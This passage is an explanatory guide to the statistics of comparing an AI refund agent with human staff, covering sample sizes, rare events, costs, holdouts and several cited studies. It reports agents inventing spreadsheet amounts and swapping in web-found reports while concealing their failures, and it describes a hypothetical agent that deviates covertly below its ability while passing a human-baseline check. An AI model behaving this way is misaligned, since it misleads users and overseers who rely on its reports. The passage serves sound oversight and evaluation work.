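Spreading the same 400 requests across 40 workers instead of 20 helps more than giving the original 20 workers ten times as many requests. However many requests k workers handle, their results are equivalent to at most k/ρ independent requests, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same worker. With ρ = 0.1, the limit for 20 workers is 200. More requests make the estimates for these 20 people more precise, but they do not show whether another 20 would behave similarly.

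That matters only if the retailer wants to generalize beyond these 20 workers. If they are its whole refund staff and it asks only how this team compares with the agent, the team is the entire reference population, and all 400 requests count fully toward the sample size. The answer would become less reliable as people joined or left the team.

The value of ρ is also uncertain. In the earlier example of five lax workers and 15 who never grant refunds outside policy, ρ was about 0.06, which gives a design effect of 2.2. An estimate from only 20 workers could easily be too high or too low, so the retailer should try several values when planning the sample.

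### Giving people and the AI the same tasks

The workers and the agent in the retailer's sample decided the same requests, so the retailer can set aside those on which both followed policy or both broke it. Those requests don't show which of them breaks policy more often. In the earlier breakdown, only the agent broke policy in 12 requests, and only the worker did in 4.

If neither were laxer, each of these 16 requests would be equally likely to fall on either side. Ignoring correlation within workers, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would then occur about 8% of the time. This is stronger evidence than the unpaired comparison gives, where chance would produce such a gap about 12% of the time, but it is still not significant at the 5% level.

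The number of paired tasks needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (d − Δ²) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference between the rates and d is the share of tasks in which exactly one side breaks policy. In the example, d is 16/400, or 4%, and the formula gives about 780 tasks instead of 1,140. If the workers' and the agent's mistakes overlapped only by chance, d would be 5.8% and the formula would again give about 1,140.

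Pairing therefore increases power when the same requests mislead both people and the agent. It helps less when the team rarely repeats the agent's mistakes, although such a team is good at finding them. In this example, the retailer gains more power by checking all the agent's decisions, which reduces the number of human tasks needed to about 620, even by the exact calculation.

### Power calculations in two studies

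A power calculation requires a guess about the size of the difference, and the guess can be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether combining people's answers with an AI's gives better results than the AI alone. In an earlier study, people had answered 80.6% of questions correctly, the AI 87.7%, and the combination 89.3%. Xu and colleagues used that study to simulate samples of different sizes and found that 90% power required 250 questions to distinguish people from the AI, but 1,500 to distinguish the combination from the AI.

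Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions. They left out 300 that were too easy for the AI and used 40% of the rest to tune their methods, leaving 952 for the main test. The combination beat the AI by only 0.4 percentage points. They estimate their power to detect a gain that small at 5.4%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

Even 1,500 questions may have been too few to detect the expected difference. If each side answered separate questions, distinguishing 87.7% from 89.3% would take about 8,400 questions per side, according to the formula for comparing two rates. Giving both sides the same questions reduces that number, but the simulations also appear to have used larger effects than the raw percentages imply.

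The retailer can avoid part of this problem by planning its sample around the smallest difference that would matter, regardless of the difference it expects. If an extra 500 refunds outside policy a month would be unacceptable, it needs to distinguish 2% from 3%, which takes about 3,800 requests in each sample.

An agent's results can also change when it repeats the same tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 programming problems. For a given agent and setting, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which should make them always choose the most likely next word, did not remove the variation.

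They used this to calculate how many runs each agent would need for a comparison with 80% power. The table uses a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median they observed.

| True improvement | Runs per agent at the 5% level | At the 1% level | At the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| 1 point | 36 | 53 | 77 |

Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many runs, as in the formula for two rates. To detect a 1-point improvement at the 5% level, each agent would need to make 18,000 attempts at the 500 problems. Those attempts would reduce only the noise in the agent's own behavior. To learn how the agent handles other problems, researchers need new tasks.

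The retailer faces this kind of noise if it reruns the agent on the 400 sampled requests to check that the files were restored properly. A rerun could produce 12 or 20 refunds outside policy by chance, so the retailer should repeat it several times before concluding that the files caused the difference.

### Rare deviations

Suppose the retailer counts something more serious, such as refunds sent to an account that does not belong to the customer. The workers do this in none of the 400 requests. The agent does it in 0.1% of its requests, or 50 times a month.

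Zero cases in the sample does not mean that the workers' true rate is zero. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n.

By this calculation, known as the rule of three, the upper limit for n = 400 is 0.75%, more than seven times the agent's rate. The retailer therefore cannot call the agent's 0.1% rate abnormal by human standards. If the workers' results correlate as in the earlier example, the 400 requests count as about 138 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2.2%.

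To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the workers would have to handle 3,000 independent requests without a case. Even if the true rate were 0.02%, that would happen only about 55% of the time. For an event this rare, the retailer is better off having software check every payment against a rule.

#### Self-driving cars

Rare events are also the main difficulty in comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. In 2013, the US death rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using the exact form of the rule of three, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

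That assumes a perfect record. If the cars' death rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take more than 500 years. If the rate were only 5% lower, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so detecting a 20% lower injury rate would take only 161 million miles.

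*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND and two companies for basing such calculations on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. That criticism applies to the retailer's 8 refunds, but less to RAND's 11 billion miles, over which the cars would cause about 99 deaths.

Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and estimated only the cars' rate. They acknowledge that the human rate is uncertain too, because it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 and drivers do not report every injury or crash. Allowing for this would require even more miles. If the retailer checks all the agent's decisions, by contrast, it knows the AI's rate and has to estimate only the human one.

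Ten years later, Waymo has driven nearly as far as their lower limit. It runs driverless taxis in five US urban areas and reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares its crash rates with human drivers' rates in the same areas, adjusted for where its cars drive most.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
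| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap, since an exact 95% interval for a count of 3 extends only to about 9. Driving 14 million miles without a serious crash would have been enough to show an improvement over the human rate in the table. Waymo's comparison needed far fewer miles than RAND's examples because the difference is much larger than 20% and serious injuries are more common than deaths.

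At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would fall just short of proving a lower death rate than that of human drivers.

More miles will not remove the other uncertainties in Waymo's comparison. The company did the analysis itself, and it acknowledges that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists. Police records miss about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Waymo adjusts for this when comparing all injury crashes, but not when comparing serious-injury crashes. Any missing serious crashes would make human drivers look safer than they are, so correcting for them would probably increase Waymo's advantage.

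#### Prescription renewals in Utah

A pilot in Utah has far fewer cases. In it, the health technology company Doctronic uses an AI system to renew prescriptions that a doctor has already written. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* and the pharmacy benefits manager Healthesystems, physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterward. Based on interviews with Doctronic's founders, Fortune (2026) instead reports 250 reviews for each category of medication and a random 10% after that.

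The number of renewals that physicians have checked is unclear. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, gives no total. About three months into the pilot, the page stated that every request still needed a practitioner's authorization. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results for the first five months and describes the sample as small, but doesn't give its size. In October 2026, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* still described physicians as approving every renewal.

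If the pilot reviewed the planned 250 cases, the AI recommended renewal in 180 of them (72%), and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The 95% confidence interval for that agreement rate is about 86% to 95%. That is precise enough to rule out the 99.2% agreement with clinicians that Doctronic claimed before the pilot, if both figures measure the same thing.

The sample provides much less information about serious harm. The state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. If 250 checked renewals contained no dangerous error, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If the next 1,000 were also free of such errors, the limit would fall to 0.24%. Fierce Healthcare quotes Doctronic as saying that many patients soon return to renew a second or third prescription. Renewals for one patient share a medical history, so they provide less information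 than the same number of renewals for different patients.

The physicians only reviewed the AI's recommendations, so the pilot provides no human rate for comparison. The results suggest that physicians disagree among themselves. When the first physician did not approve a renewal, a second one reviewed it, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases. The second physician therefore approved about two thirds of the renewals that the first had not. Without a human rate, it is hard to say whether 91% agreement is worse than one physician would achieve with another.

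Spot checks of 10% will not reliably catch rare errors either. If the AI made five dangerous renewals in a month, a random 10% sample would have only about a 41% chance of including any of them. Utah has approved a similar plan for Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), physicians will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 afterward, and then at least 10% a month. If all 500 early cases were free of dangerous errors, the rate could still be 0.6%. That rate may be acceptable for skin creams, which carry less risk than many of the drugs Doctronic renews.

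### Testing every month and counting many behaviors

A retailer that repeats its comparison will eventually get a false alarm. If the agent and the workers really behave alike, each monthly test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of suggesting otherwise. Over a year of separate samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Testing several behaviors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the retailer tests ten unrelated behaviors in one month, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. If it tests all ten every month, it can expect six false alarms a year.

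The simplest remedy for the monthly tests is to test less often, with more data each time. A monthly sample of 400 on each side has 38% power to distinguish 2% from 4%. Three months of samples give 1,200 on each side, slightly more than the 1,140 needed for 80% power. Replacing twelve monthly tests with four quarterly ones also reduces the chance of a false alarm over the year from 46% to about 19%, but the retailer would notice a problem later. It should also rotate the workers, since new requests for the same 20 people add little information.

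Some supervisors will want to look at the growing total every month. Each look adds to the chance of a false alarm, though by less than a test on a separate sample would, because the data overlap. After ten equally spaced looks at the 5% level, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 19%. The retailer can bring it back to 5% by using roughly the 1% level at each look. It has to fix the number of looks and the threshold in advance, because stopping as soon as the numbers look bad causes the extra false alarms.

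When the retailer tests several behaviors, it can divide the 5% significance level by the number of tests, a method called the Bonferroni correction. With ten behaviors, it tests each one at the 0.5% level, and the required sample grows by about 70%, from 1,140 to about 1,930 tasks on each side.

The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. The retailer sorts its p-values, the probabilities of seeing gaps this large by chance, from smallest to largest. With three behaviors, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the last with 5%, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. P-values of 0.4%, 2% and 3% would all pass, but only the first would pass under the Bonferroni correction. Xu and colleagues used Holm's method for ten comparisons among people, the AI and three ways of combining them.

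Strict thresholds also make it easier to miss a real problem. The retailer could choose one or two behaviors in advance for formal tests and treat differences in the others as reasons to read some files. If one of those differences looks serious, the retailer can draw a fresh sample and test that behavior again. When there is no real difference, the probability of a false alarm in both tests at the 5% level is 0.25%. But if each sample has 80% power, a real difference will show up in both tests only 64% of the time, so the retailer should make the second sample larger.

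## What human samples cost and how to make them cheaper

People have to be paid for every task they redo, so a larger sample is also a larger bill. The total is roughly

C = F + n × (h × w + k).

Here n is the number of tasks, h is the hours each one takes and w is the hourly pay. k is the cost of coding the results for one task, and F is the cost of recruitment and set-up, such as restoring the files and briefing the workers.

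Suppose a refund request takes one of the retailer's workers 10 minutes at $30 an hour, or $5. Coding the worker's decision and the agent's takes 3 minutes each, which adds $3. The retailer then pays $3,200 for 400 requests, plus perhaps a few thousand dollars for set-up the first time.

Outside workers may charge more. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues hired 48 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, to do 16 office tasks such as analyzing data and designing a web page. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. Two versions of OpenHands, an open-source AI agent, did the same tasks for $0.94 and $2.39 per task, though less reliably.

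At $24.79 each, 400 refund requests would cost about $9,900 a month. The 7,800 requests needed to tell a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% would cost about $193,000, and the 12,400 needed according to the exact calculation would cost $307,000. These estimates are probably too high, because handling a refund request takes less time than designing a web page. But the freelancers were allowed to use AI tools, and work without AI might cost more.

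### How much of the savings the check consumes

At these prices, using the more expensive of the two agents instead of people saves $22.40 per request, or $1.12 million a month for 50,000 requests. Having people redo 400 of those requests uses up 0.9% of the savings, and having them redo 7,800 uses up 17%.

If people cost a per task, the agent costs b, and people redo n of N tasks, the share is

(n × a) / (N × (a − b)).

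When the agent is much cheaper than people, this is close to n/N, the fraction of tasks that people redo. Lower wages barely change it, because they reduce both the cost of the check and the savings from automation.

The size of the workload matters much more. A shop with 1,000 requests a month needs about as many human decisions as the retailer to estimate long-run rates, but 400 decisions would cost 44% of its monthly savings. Spreading the sample over a year would cost less than 4% of its savings for that year, but the estimate would take a year to complete.

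The retailer should also consider what the check might prevent. If the average refund is $40, the agent's 1,000 extra refunds a month cost $40,000, which justifies spending $9,900 to discover them. An agent that breaks policy in 0.2% of cases instead of 0.1% causes only 50 extra violations a month. If the large sample led to a fix that prevented a year of these violations, the sample would cost about $320 for each one prevented. That is too much to stop a $40 refund, but it may be reasonable if each violation exposes a customer's bank details.

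### Longer tasks

Human samples become much more expensive as tasks get longer. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) describes a set of professional tasks that OpenAI assembled to compare AI models with experienced workers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses whole freelance projects, including architecture, game development and video work. The table compares both with the retailer's refund requests.

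| Task | Average human time | Average labor cost | Labor cost of 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund request (invented) | 10 minutes | $5 | $2,000 |
| GDPval | 6.7 hours | $361 | $144,000 |
| Remote Labor Index | 28.9 hours | $633 | $253,000 |

The figures for both studies rely on times the professionals reported themselves. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the hours by the median wage for each occupation, which probably understates the cost of their experts, who averaged 14 years of experience. Another summary in the same paper gives an average of $398 per task.

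A few very large jobs account for much of the expense. The median Remote Labor Index project cost $200, less than a third of the average. An organization that budgeted the median for each project in a random sample of 400 would set aside $80,000 but could expect to pay $253,000.

Coding costs also depend on the work. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a GDPval deliverable, at a cost of $86. At that rate, coding 400 tasks would add $34,000. Mazeika and colleagues had three people judge each AI deliverable against the human one, but each judgment took only 11.4 minutes on average. The judges only had to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. A narrow question like this saves money, but judges answering it could miss a deviation that doesn't affect the finished product.

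Even specialist organizations often lack human results for long tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated the software tasks it uses to measure AI abilities. The update, Time Horizon 1.1, increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but the number of these with measured human times fell from 6 to 5. METR estimated the times for the other 26.

The cost would be considerable, though METR does not give it as the reason. Three attempts at each of the 26 tasks would take at least 624 hours. At the $50 to $150 an hour that METR has paid developers in its productivity experiments, they would cost $31,000 to $94,000, not counting failed attempts. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models can do almost all of it, so the next set will need even longer tasks.

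An agent that does month-long projects might finish only 30 of them a month. Having people redo 400 would mean repeating more than a year of the agent's work, which would use up all the savings. The organization would have to accept a small sample that reveals only large differences, or have people redo selected steps instead of whole projects.

Letting people use AI saves only a modest amount of time. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' recorded times on 220 GDPval tasks and found that those who used AI spent about 23% less time. Using AI also raised the standard, since the model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the work of AI-assisted experts only about half as often as the work of experts working alone. An organization that wants a human reference independent of AI would have to give up this time saving.

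### Sampling more where the risk is greater

The retailer can learn more from the same number of tasks by sampling some kinds of request more heavily. Suppose 5,000 of the month's requests are for large sums, and workers grant 11% of these outside policy. For the other 45,000 the rate is 1%, so the overall rate is 2%. A simple random sample of 400 would include only about 40 large requests.

The retailer could instead draw 100 large requests and 300 small ones. Each large request then stands for 50 others like it and each small one for 150. If workers grant 11 of the large requests and 3 of the small ones outside policy, the estimate for the month is

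11 × 50 + 3 × 150 = 1,000 refunds, or 2%.

Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 14/400, or 3.5%. With them, the estimate is about as precise as one from 540 requests drawn at random, so the sample costs roughly a quarter less.

If the retailer went further and sampled 200 requests of each kind, it would learn more about large refunds, but its overall estimate would be only slightly more precise than one from a simple random sample. Each small request would represent 225 others, so a single refund outside policy among the sampled small requests would raise the estimate by nearly half a percentage point.

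The retailer could also sample more heavily where a second model disagreed with the agent or where a customer complained. The weights are correct only if every request has a known chance of selection above zero. If the retailer never samples requests that look harmless, weighting can't show how the agent handles them, and they may well include a covert deviation.

### Reusing a human baseline

Twelve monthly samples of 400 would cost about $119,000 at the freelance price. A single sample of 1,600, reused all year, would cost $40,000 and give a more precise estimate than any one monthly sample. After each update, the retailer could run the agent on the same 1,600 requests and still compare decisions case by case.

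This works as long as the policy, the customers and the staff's habits stay much the same. A new returns policy makes the old decisions useless for any request it affects. Customers may also change their stories once they learn what persuades the agent. Redoing 50 requests a month would not reliably reveal such a change, because at a 2% rate the retailer would expect only one out-of-policy refund among them. The retailer would do better to decide in advance which events, such as a policy change or a new type of product, require a new baseline.

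Reuse also repeats any error in the baseline. If the workers' rate was measured at 1.5% by chance when it was really 2%, the agent would look worse than it should in every comparison that year. Human figures can also need correcting for other reasons, as when METR updated its tasks and changed the human time estimates for 26 of them.

The old requests must also stay out of the agent's training data, or the agent may learn the answers. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private for this reason.

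### Using records from before automation

The retailer's staff handled refunds before the agent did, and their decisions may still be on file. If so, the retailer pays only for coding them. At $1.50 each, coding 7,800 decisions would cost $11,700, compared with $193,000 for having freelancers redo that many requests. Old records are therefore particularly useful for studying rare behavior. Records that are old enough also come from workers who had no chatbot to consult.

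Mazeika and colleagues saved money in a similar way by buying finished work from freelancers for an average of $41 per project, a small fraction of its original cost. They collected 550 projects, but their final set had only 240, including some from other sources, so each usable project cost more than twice that average. The freelancers supplied the samples themselves and presumably did not offer their worst work, so the collection can show what good work looks like but not how often people make mistakes. The retailer avoids this problem by drawing its old cases at random.

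Privacy can limit how useful a record of human work is. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 real Upwork jobs that clients had paid for. The experts who prepared the jobs for testing AI agents did not see the original freelancers' deliverables or their messages with clients. The payments show that clients accepted the work, but not how the freelancers did it.

Comparing old human decisions with new AI decisions can mislead if the work has changed in the meantime. The retailer can correct for changes it can measure by weighting the old decisions. For example, if late returns have risen from 10% to 20% of requests, it can give the old late returns more weight. Weighting doesn't help with changes that the files don't record, such as more convincing fake photos.

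### Adding predictions to a small sample

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a small human sample with a model's predictions for many more tasks. The retailer has a model read all 50,000 requests and predict for each whether a worker would grant a refund outside policy. It then corrects the result using the requests that people actually handled:

estimated human rate = average prediction for all requests + average of (human result − prediction) in the sample.

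Suppose the model predicts such a refund in 1,350 of the 50,000 requests, or 2.7%. Among the 400 sampled requests, it predicts 10 refunds, or 2.5%, but the workers granted 8, or 2%. The model is 0.5 percentage points too high in the sample, and subtracting that from 2.7% gives a corrected estimate of 2.2%.

If 7 of the workers' 8 refunds were among the model's 10, the prediction was wrong for only 4 requests, 3 that it wrongly included and 1 that it missed. The uncertainty now comes mainly from these 4 errors instead of the 8 refunds. If we ignore correlation within workers, the estimate is about as precise as one from 770 human decisions, so the retailer has saved about 370 tasks, worth $9,200 at the freelance price. But this only saves money if the predictions are cheap. At $0.94 each, which is what the cheaper OpenHands agent cost per task, 50,000 predictions would cost $47,000.

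The method requires a random sample and a model that did not learn from those 400 decisions. The model need not be accurate, because the correction removes its average error, but a poor model saves little. If only 4 of its 10 predictions were right, it would make 10 errors, and the estimate would be less precise than one from the human sample alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the predictions less weight, and the 400 decisions would then give about as precise an estimate as 490 would without the model.

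Predicting 7 of 8 refunds outside policy is probably unrealistic, since a request that a tired worker grants by mistake may look like any other. The method is more promising for common choices that follow from the file, such as whether a worker would offer a replacement.

Having a model code every decision and people code only some of them could also reduce coding costs. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If each side wins about half the comparisons, 66% agreement means a correlation of only about 0.32, so the grader's predictions would save about a tenth of the human grading.

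### Leaving some real cases with people

In a live holdout, the organization randomly assigns a small share of incoming cases to staff, and their decisions take effect. The retailer might send 620 of its 50,000 monthly requests to staff and the rest to the agent. It has to handle those requests anyway, so the holdout costs only the difference between human and AI labor. At the earlier prices, that is $22.40 per request, or about $13,900 a month.

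The agent is so cheap that this saves only about 10% of the labor cost of redoing the same number of requests. The larger saving is in set-up, since nobody has to restore old files or build a copy of the payment system. Staff can also talk to real customers instead of working from recorded conversations that no longer fit their answers.

The main disadvantage is that the workers and the agent handle different requests, so the retailer has no disagreements between them to review. It can get some by having the agent also decide the 620 requests without carrying out its decisions. This costs at most another $2.39 per request, but it works only for the first decision in a conversation.

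#### A field experiment with job interviews

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, report a large experiment that used random assignment in this way. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups:

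| Who conducted the interview | Applications |
|---|---|
| AI voice agent | 40,103 |
| Human recruiter | 13,557 |
| Whichever the applicant chose | 13,396 |

The AI agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made all the hiring decisions.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received a job offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. In a survey, only 15% of the firm's recruiters had predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% had predicted fewer.

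A small sample would have missed the difference between 8.70% and 9.73%. By the standard formula, detecting it with 80% power requires about 12,400 applications in each group. The human interviews were affordable because the firm needed them anyway and wages were low. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview cost about $2.48 in a low-wage market, or roughly $34,000 for 13,557 full interviews, although they caution that this is an adjusted estimate and not a figure from the firm's accounts.

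Testing on live interviews also revealed effects that redoing old interviews could not have shown. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and the AI had technical problems in 7% of cases. Among remote applicants who started a job, the median time from interview to offer was 6.7 days after an AI interview and 2.6 days after a human one, because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted.

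The offer rates are harder to interpret because recruiters evaluated some applicants after interviewing them, but judged the AI-interviewed applicants from a recording and transcript. Recruiters may be more generous when they have not met the applicant. But applicants who accepted an offer after an AI interview were 6% more likely to still be employed after a month, which suggests that the recruiters had not just lowered their standards. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that these hires were no less productive, and that the AI's interviews were more consistent than the recruiters'. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the firm after the experiment ended.

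#### Running a holdout for refunds

The retailer should count every case under its original assignment, as the experiment did. Applicants who refused to speak to the AI stayed in the AI group. If the refund agent passes difficult requests to staff, those requests should still count toward the agent's group. Otherwise staff would appear to make more mistakes because they handled the hardest cases.

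A permanent holdout also needs staff who still know the job. At 10 minutes each, 620 requests a month take about 103 hours, less than one full-time position. One person could do them all, but the sample would reflect that person's habits. If 20 workers shared the requests, each would spend about five hours a month on them, and with so little practice they may no longer decide refunds the way full-time staff once did.

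## When the AI does better than people, or works differently

The calculations so far have mostly concerned an agent that breaks policy more often than the staff, but some agents will break it less often. For those agents, the human reference can mislead the retailer. A test for any difference from people flags an improvement as readily as misconduct, and a capable agent can meet a standard of "no worse than people" while performing far below its ability.

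Suppose an agent grants 0.2% of refunds outside policy. In 400 requests it would typically grant 1, compared with the workers' 8. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about 4% of the time, so at the 5% level the retailer would conclude that the agent behaves abnormally. The original agent, which granted 16 such refunds, would pass the same test because its gap with the workers was not significant. A supervisor who relied on this test would therefore investigate only the better agent.

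### Deviation behind a good record

Suppose an agent grants 1.5% of refunds outside policy when it is capable of keeping the rate to 0.2%. That comes to 750 refunds a month instead of 100. The agent looks like an improvement over the staff, who grant about 1,000, but the 650 avoidable refunds may have a single cause. For example, the agent may pay whenever a customer threatens to post a bad review.

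The human sample does not reveal the problem. In 400 requests, the agent would grant about 6 refunds outside policy and the workers 8, so any margin based on human error rates would let the agent pass. The more mistakes people make, the more the agent can deviate without being noticed.

The retailer might still notice a pattern if it reads the 6 cases. About 5 would involve a threatened review, whereas the workers' 8 would probably have several causes, such as haste or a misread date. Comparing the kinds of mistakes can therefore reveal a pattern that comparing the rates does not, although 6 cases are very few.

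### Different methods

People and agents may also reach the same result in different ways. Wang and colleagues recorded how four AI agents and the 48 freelancers whose labor prices were used earlier worked on the same 16 office tasks. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of OpenHands, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers logged mouse and keyboard actions, commands and screenshots. A language model then grouped the actions into steps so the researchers could match a person's work to an agent's.

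At a coarse level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, nearly always in the same order, but they often carried out those steps differently. Agents had a program-use rate of 93.8% and wrote code even to make slides and design logos, where people mostly used visual tools. When the steps were compared in finer detail, the agents' work matched 34.9% of the steps of people who also used programs, but only 7.1% of the steps of people who did not. On tasks that both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time than people.

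None of these differences breaches a mandate, unless the employer had required a particular tool. The agents' real faults were that their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's and that they sometimes concealed their failures. One agent could not read a set of scanned bills, so it invented plausible amounts and put them in a spreadsheet, without mentioning this even in its own reasoning. Another could not read the company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports to use instead.

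Comparing the agent's steps with a person's would not have exposed the invented amounts. Wang and colleagues found that the description of an agent's step often repeated the user's instruction, such as writing a script to extract data from receipts, when the agent had made the data up. A supervisor making this comparison would see a large, harmless difference in the use of code and miss the fabrication.

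People's methods also vary with their tools. The workflows of freelancers who worked without AI matched one another 84.0% of the time, while the workflows of freelancers who had AI do a whole task matched those of unassisted freelancers only 40.3% of the time. The agents in this study ran on models from 2024 and 2025. Agents built on newer models may fail less often, but they will not necessarily work more like people.

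### Following the rules more strictly than people

A difference can also arise because the AI follows its instructions better. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment that researchers had previously run with 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal in a war crimes case and had four versions. The defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

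GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent and not on sympathy, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. If precedent was supposed to settle the case, the judges deviated from the law, and a test that used their decisions as the reference would have flagged GPT-4o for following it. The human evidence is thin, however, because with only 31 judges, an even split would put about eight on each version of the case.

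Eric Posner described a follow-up in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Human judges and AI models had to determine which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally made factual or legal errors, while the models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes.

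Posner pointed out that law students, like the models, tend to apply the law rigidly, and asked whether anyone would want students as judges. He did not conclude that the models were better judges. The choice of reference population matters here because the same AI could look abnormal next to experienced judges and ordinary next to students.

A Washington Post article excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggests that the judges' departures from the rules may show fallibility, wisdom, or both. The experiments cannot settle which, because the answer depends on what judges are for. Refunds raise the same problem. Suppose a customer returns an item two days late because she was in the hospital, and the policy makes no exception. Most workers might give the refund, while the agent refuses. The retailer cannot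 say who deviated until it decides whether it wants the written policy or the workers' discretion.

#### Training toward approved behavior

Such differences may come partly from how developers train models. After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further so that people approve of its answers, a step called alignment. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, argue that aligned models therefore predict that people will behave as they should, which is often not how they do behave.

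Researchers compared 120 models before and after alignment, using 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. Each model gave the probability that a person would make a particular choice, such as accepting an offer. The researchers then measured how well these probabilities correlated with the real decisions. The version before alignment did better in 213 of the 235 valid comparisons, and the aligned version in 22.

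The result reversed for simpler choices. Aligned models did better about four times as often in single-round games, and about twice as often when people chose between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment hurts prediction once people start responding to each other's past behavior, for instance by retaliating.

This study measured how well models predict people, and an agent may not act the way it predicts others will. But if alignment affects an agent's own behavior in a similar way, the refund agent might differ from the staff mostly in long disputes or with returning customers. A worker might become stricter after a customer's third odd claim, while the agent still judges each claim on its merits. That difference would come from the agent's intended training, and the retailer could reasonably prefer either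 approach.

### Why statistical significance is not enough

With enough data, almost any difference from people becomes significant. Suppose that workers grant 2% of refunds outside policy and the agent 1.8%. If the retailer had 50,000 decisions from each, the standard error of the difference would be

√((0.0196 + 0.0177) / 50,000) ≈ 0.086 percentage points.

The gap of 0.2 points is 2.3 times its standard error, so it is significant at the 5% level, but the agent is slightly better than the staff. The p-value depends on sample size as well as the size of the difference. With 400 decisions on each side, even an agent that broke policy twice as often as the staff did not produce a significant result.

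Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, had this problem when they tested whether AI models can stand in for human participants in research. They rebuilt 12 classic experiments in psychology and economics and ran ten models through them, each with four different sets of instructions. For each result, they divided the difference between the AI's effect and the human effect by its standard error:

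Z = (AI effect − human effect) / √(SE(AI)² + SE(human)²).

Liu and colleagues combined these values across all the experiments. The test rejected every model at p < 0.001, so it could not distinguish a fairly good imitation from a bad one. They explain that even small systematic deviations become highly significant in samples this large.

They used two scores instead. One estimates the probability that the human and AI data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. In its simple form, it is

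π(human) × π(AI) + (1 − π(human)) × (1 − π(AI)),

where each π is the probability, given that group's data, that the effect is real. If the human evidence is evenly balanced, π(human) is 0.5 and the score is 0.5 whatever the AI does. An AI therefore does not lose points for failing to reproduce noise in a small human sample.

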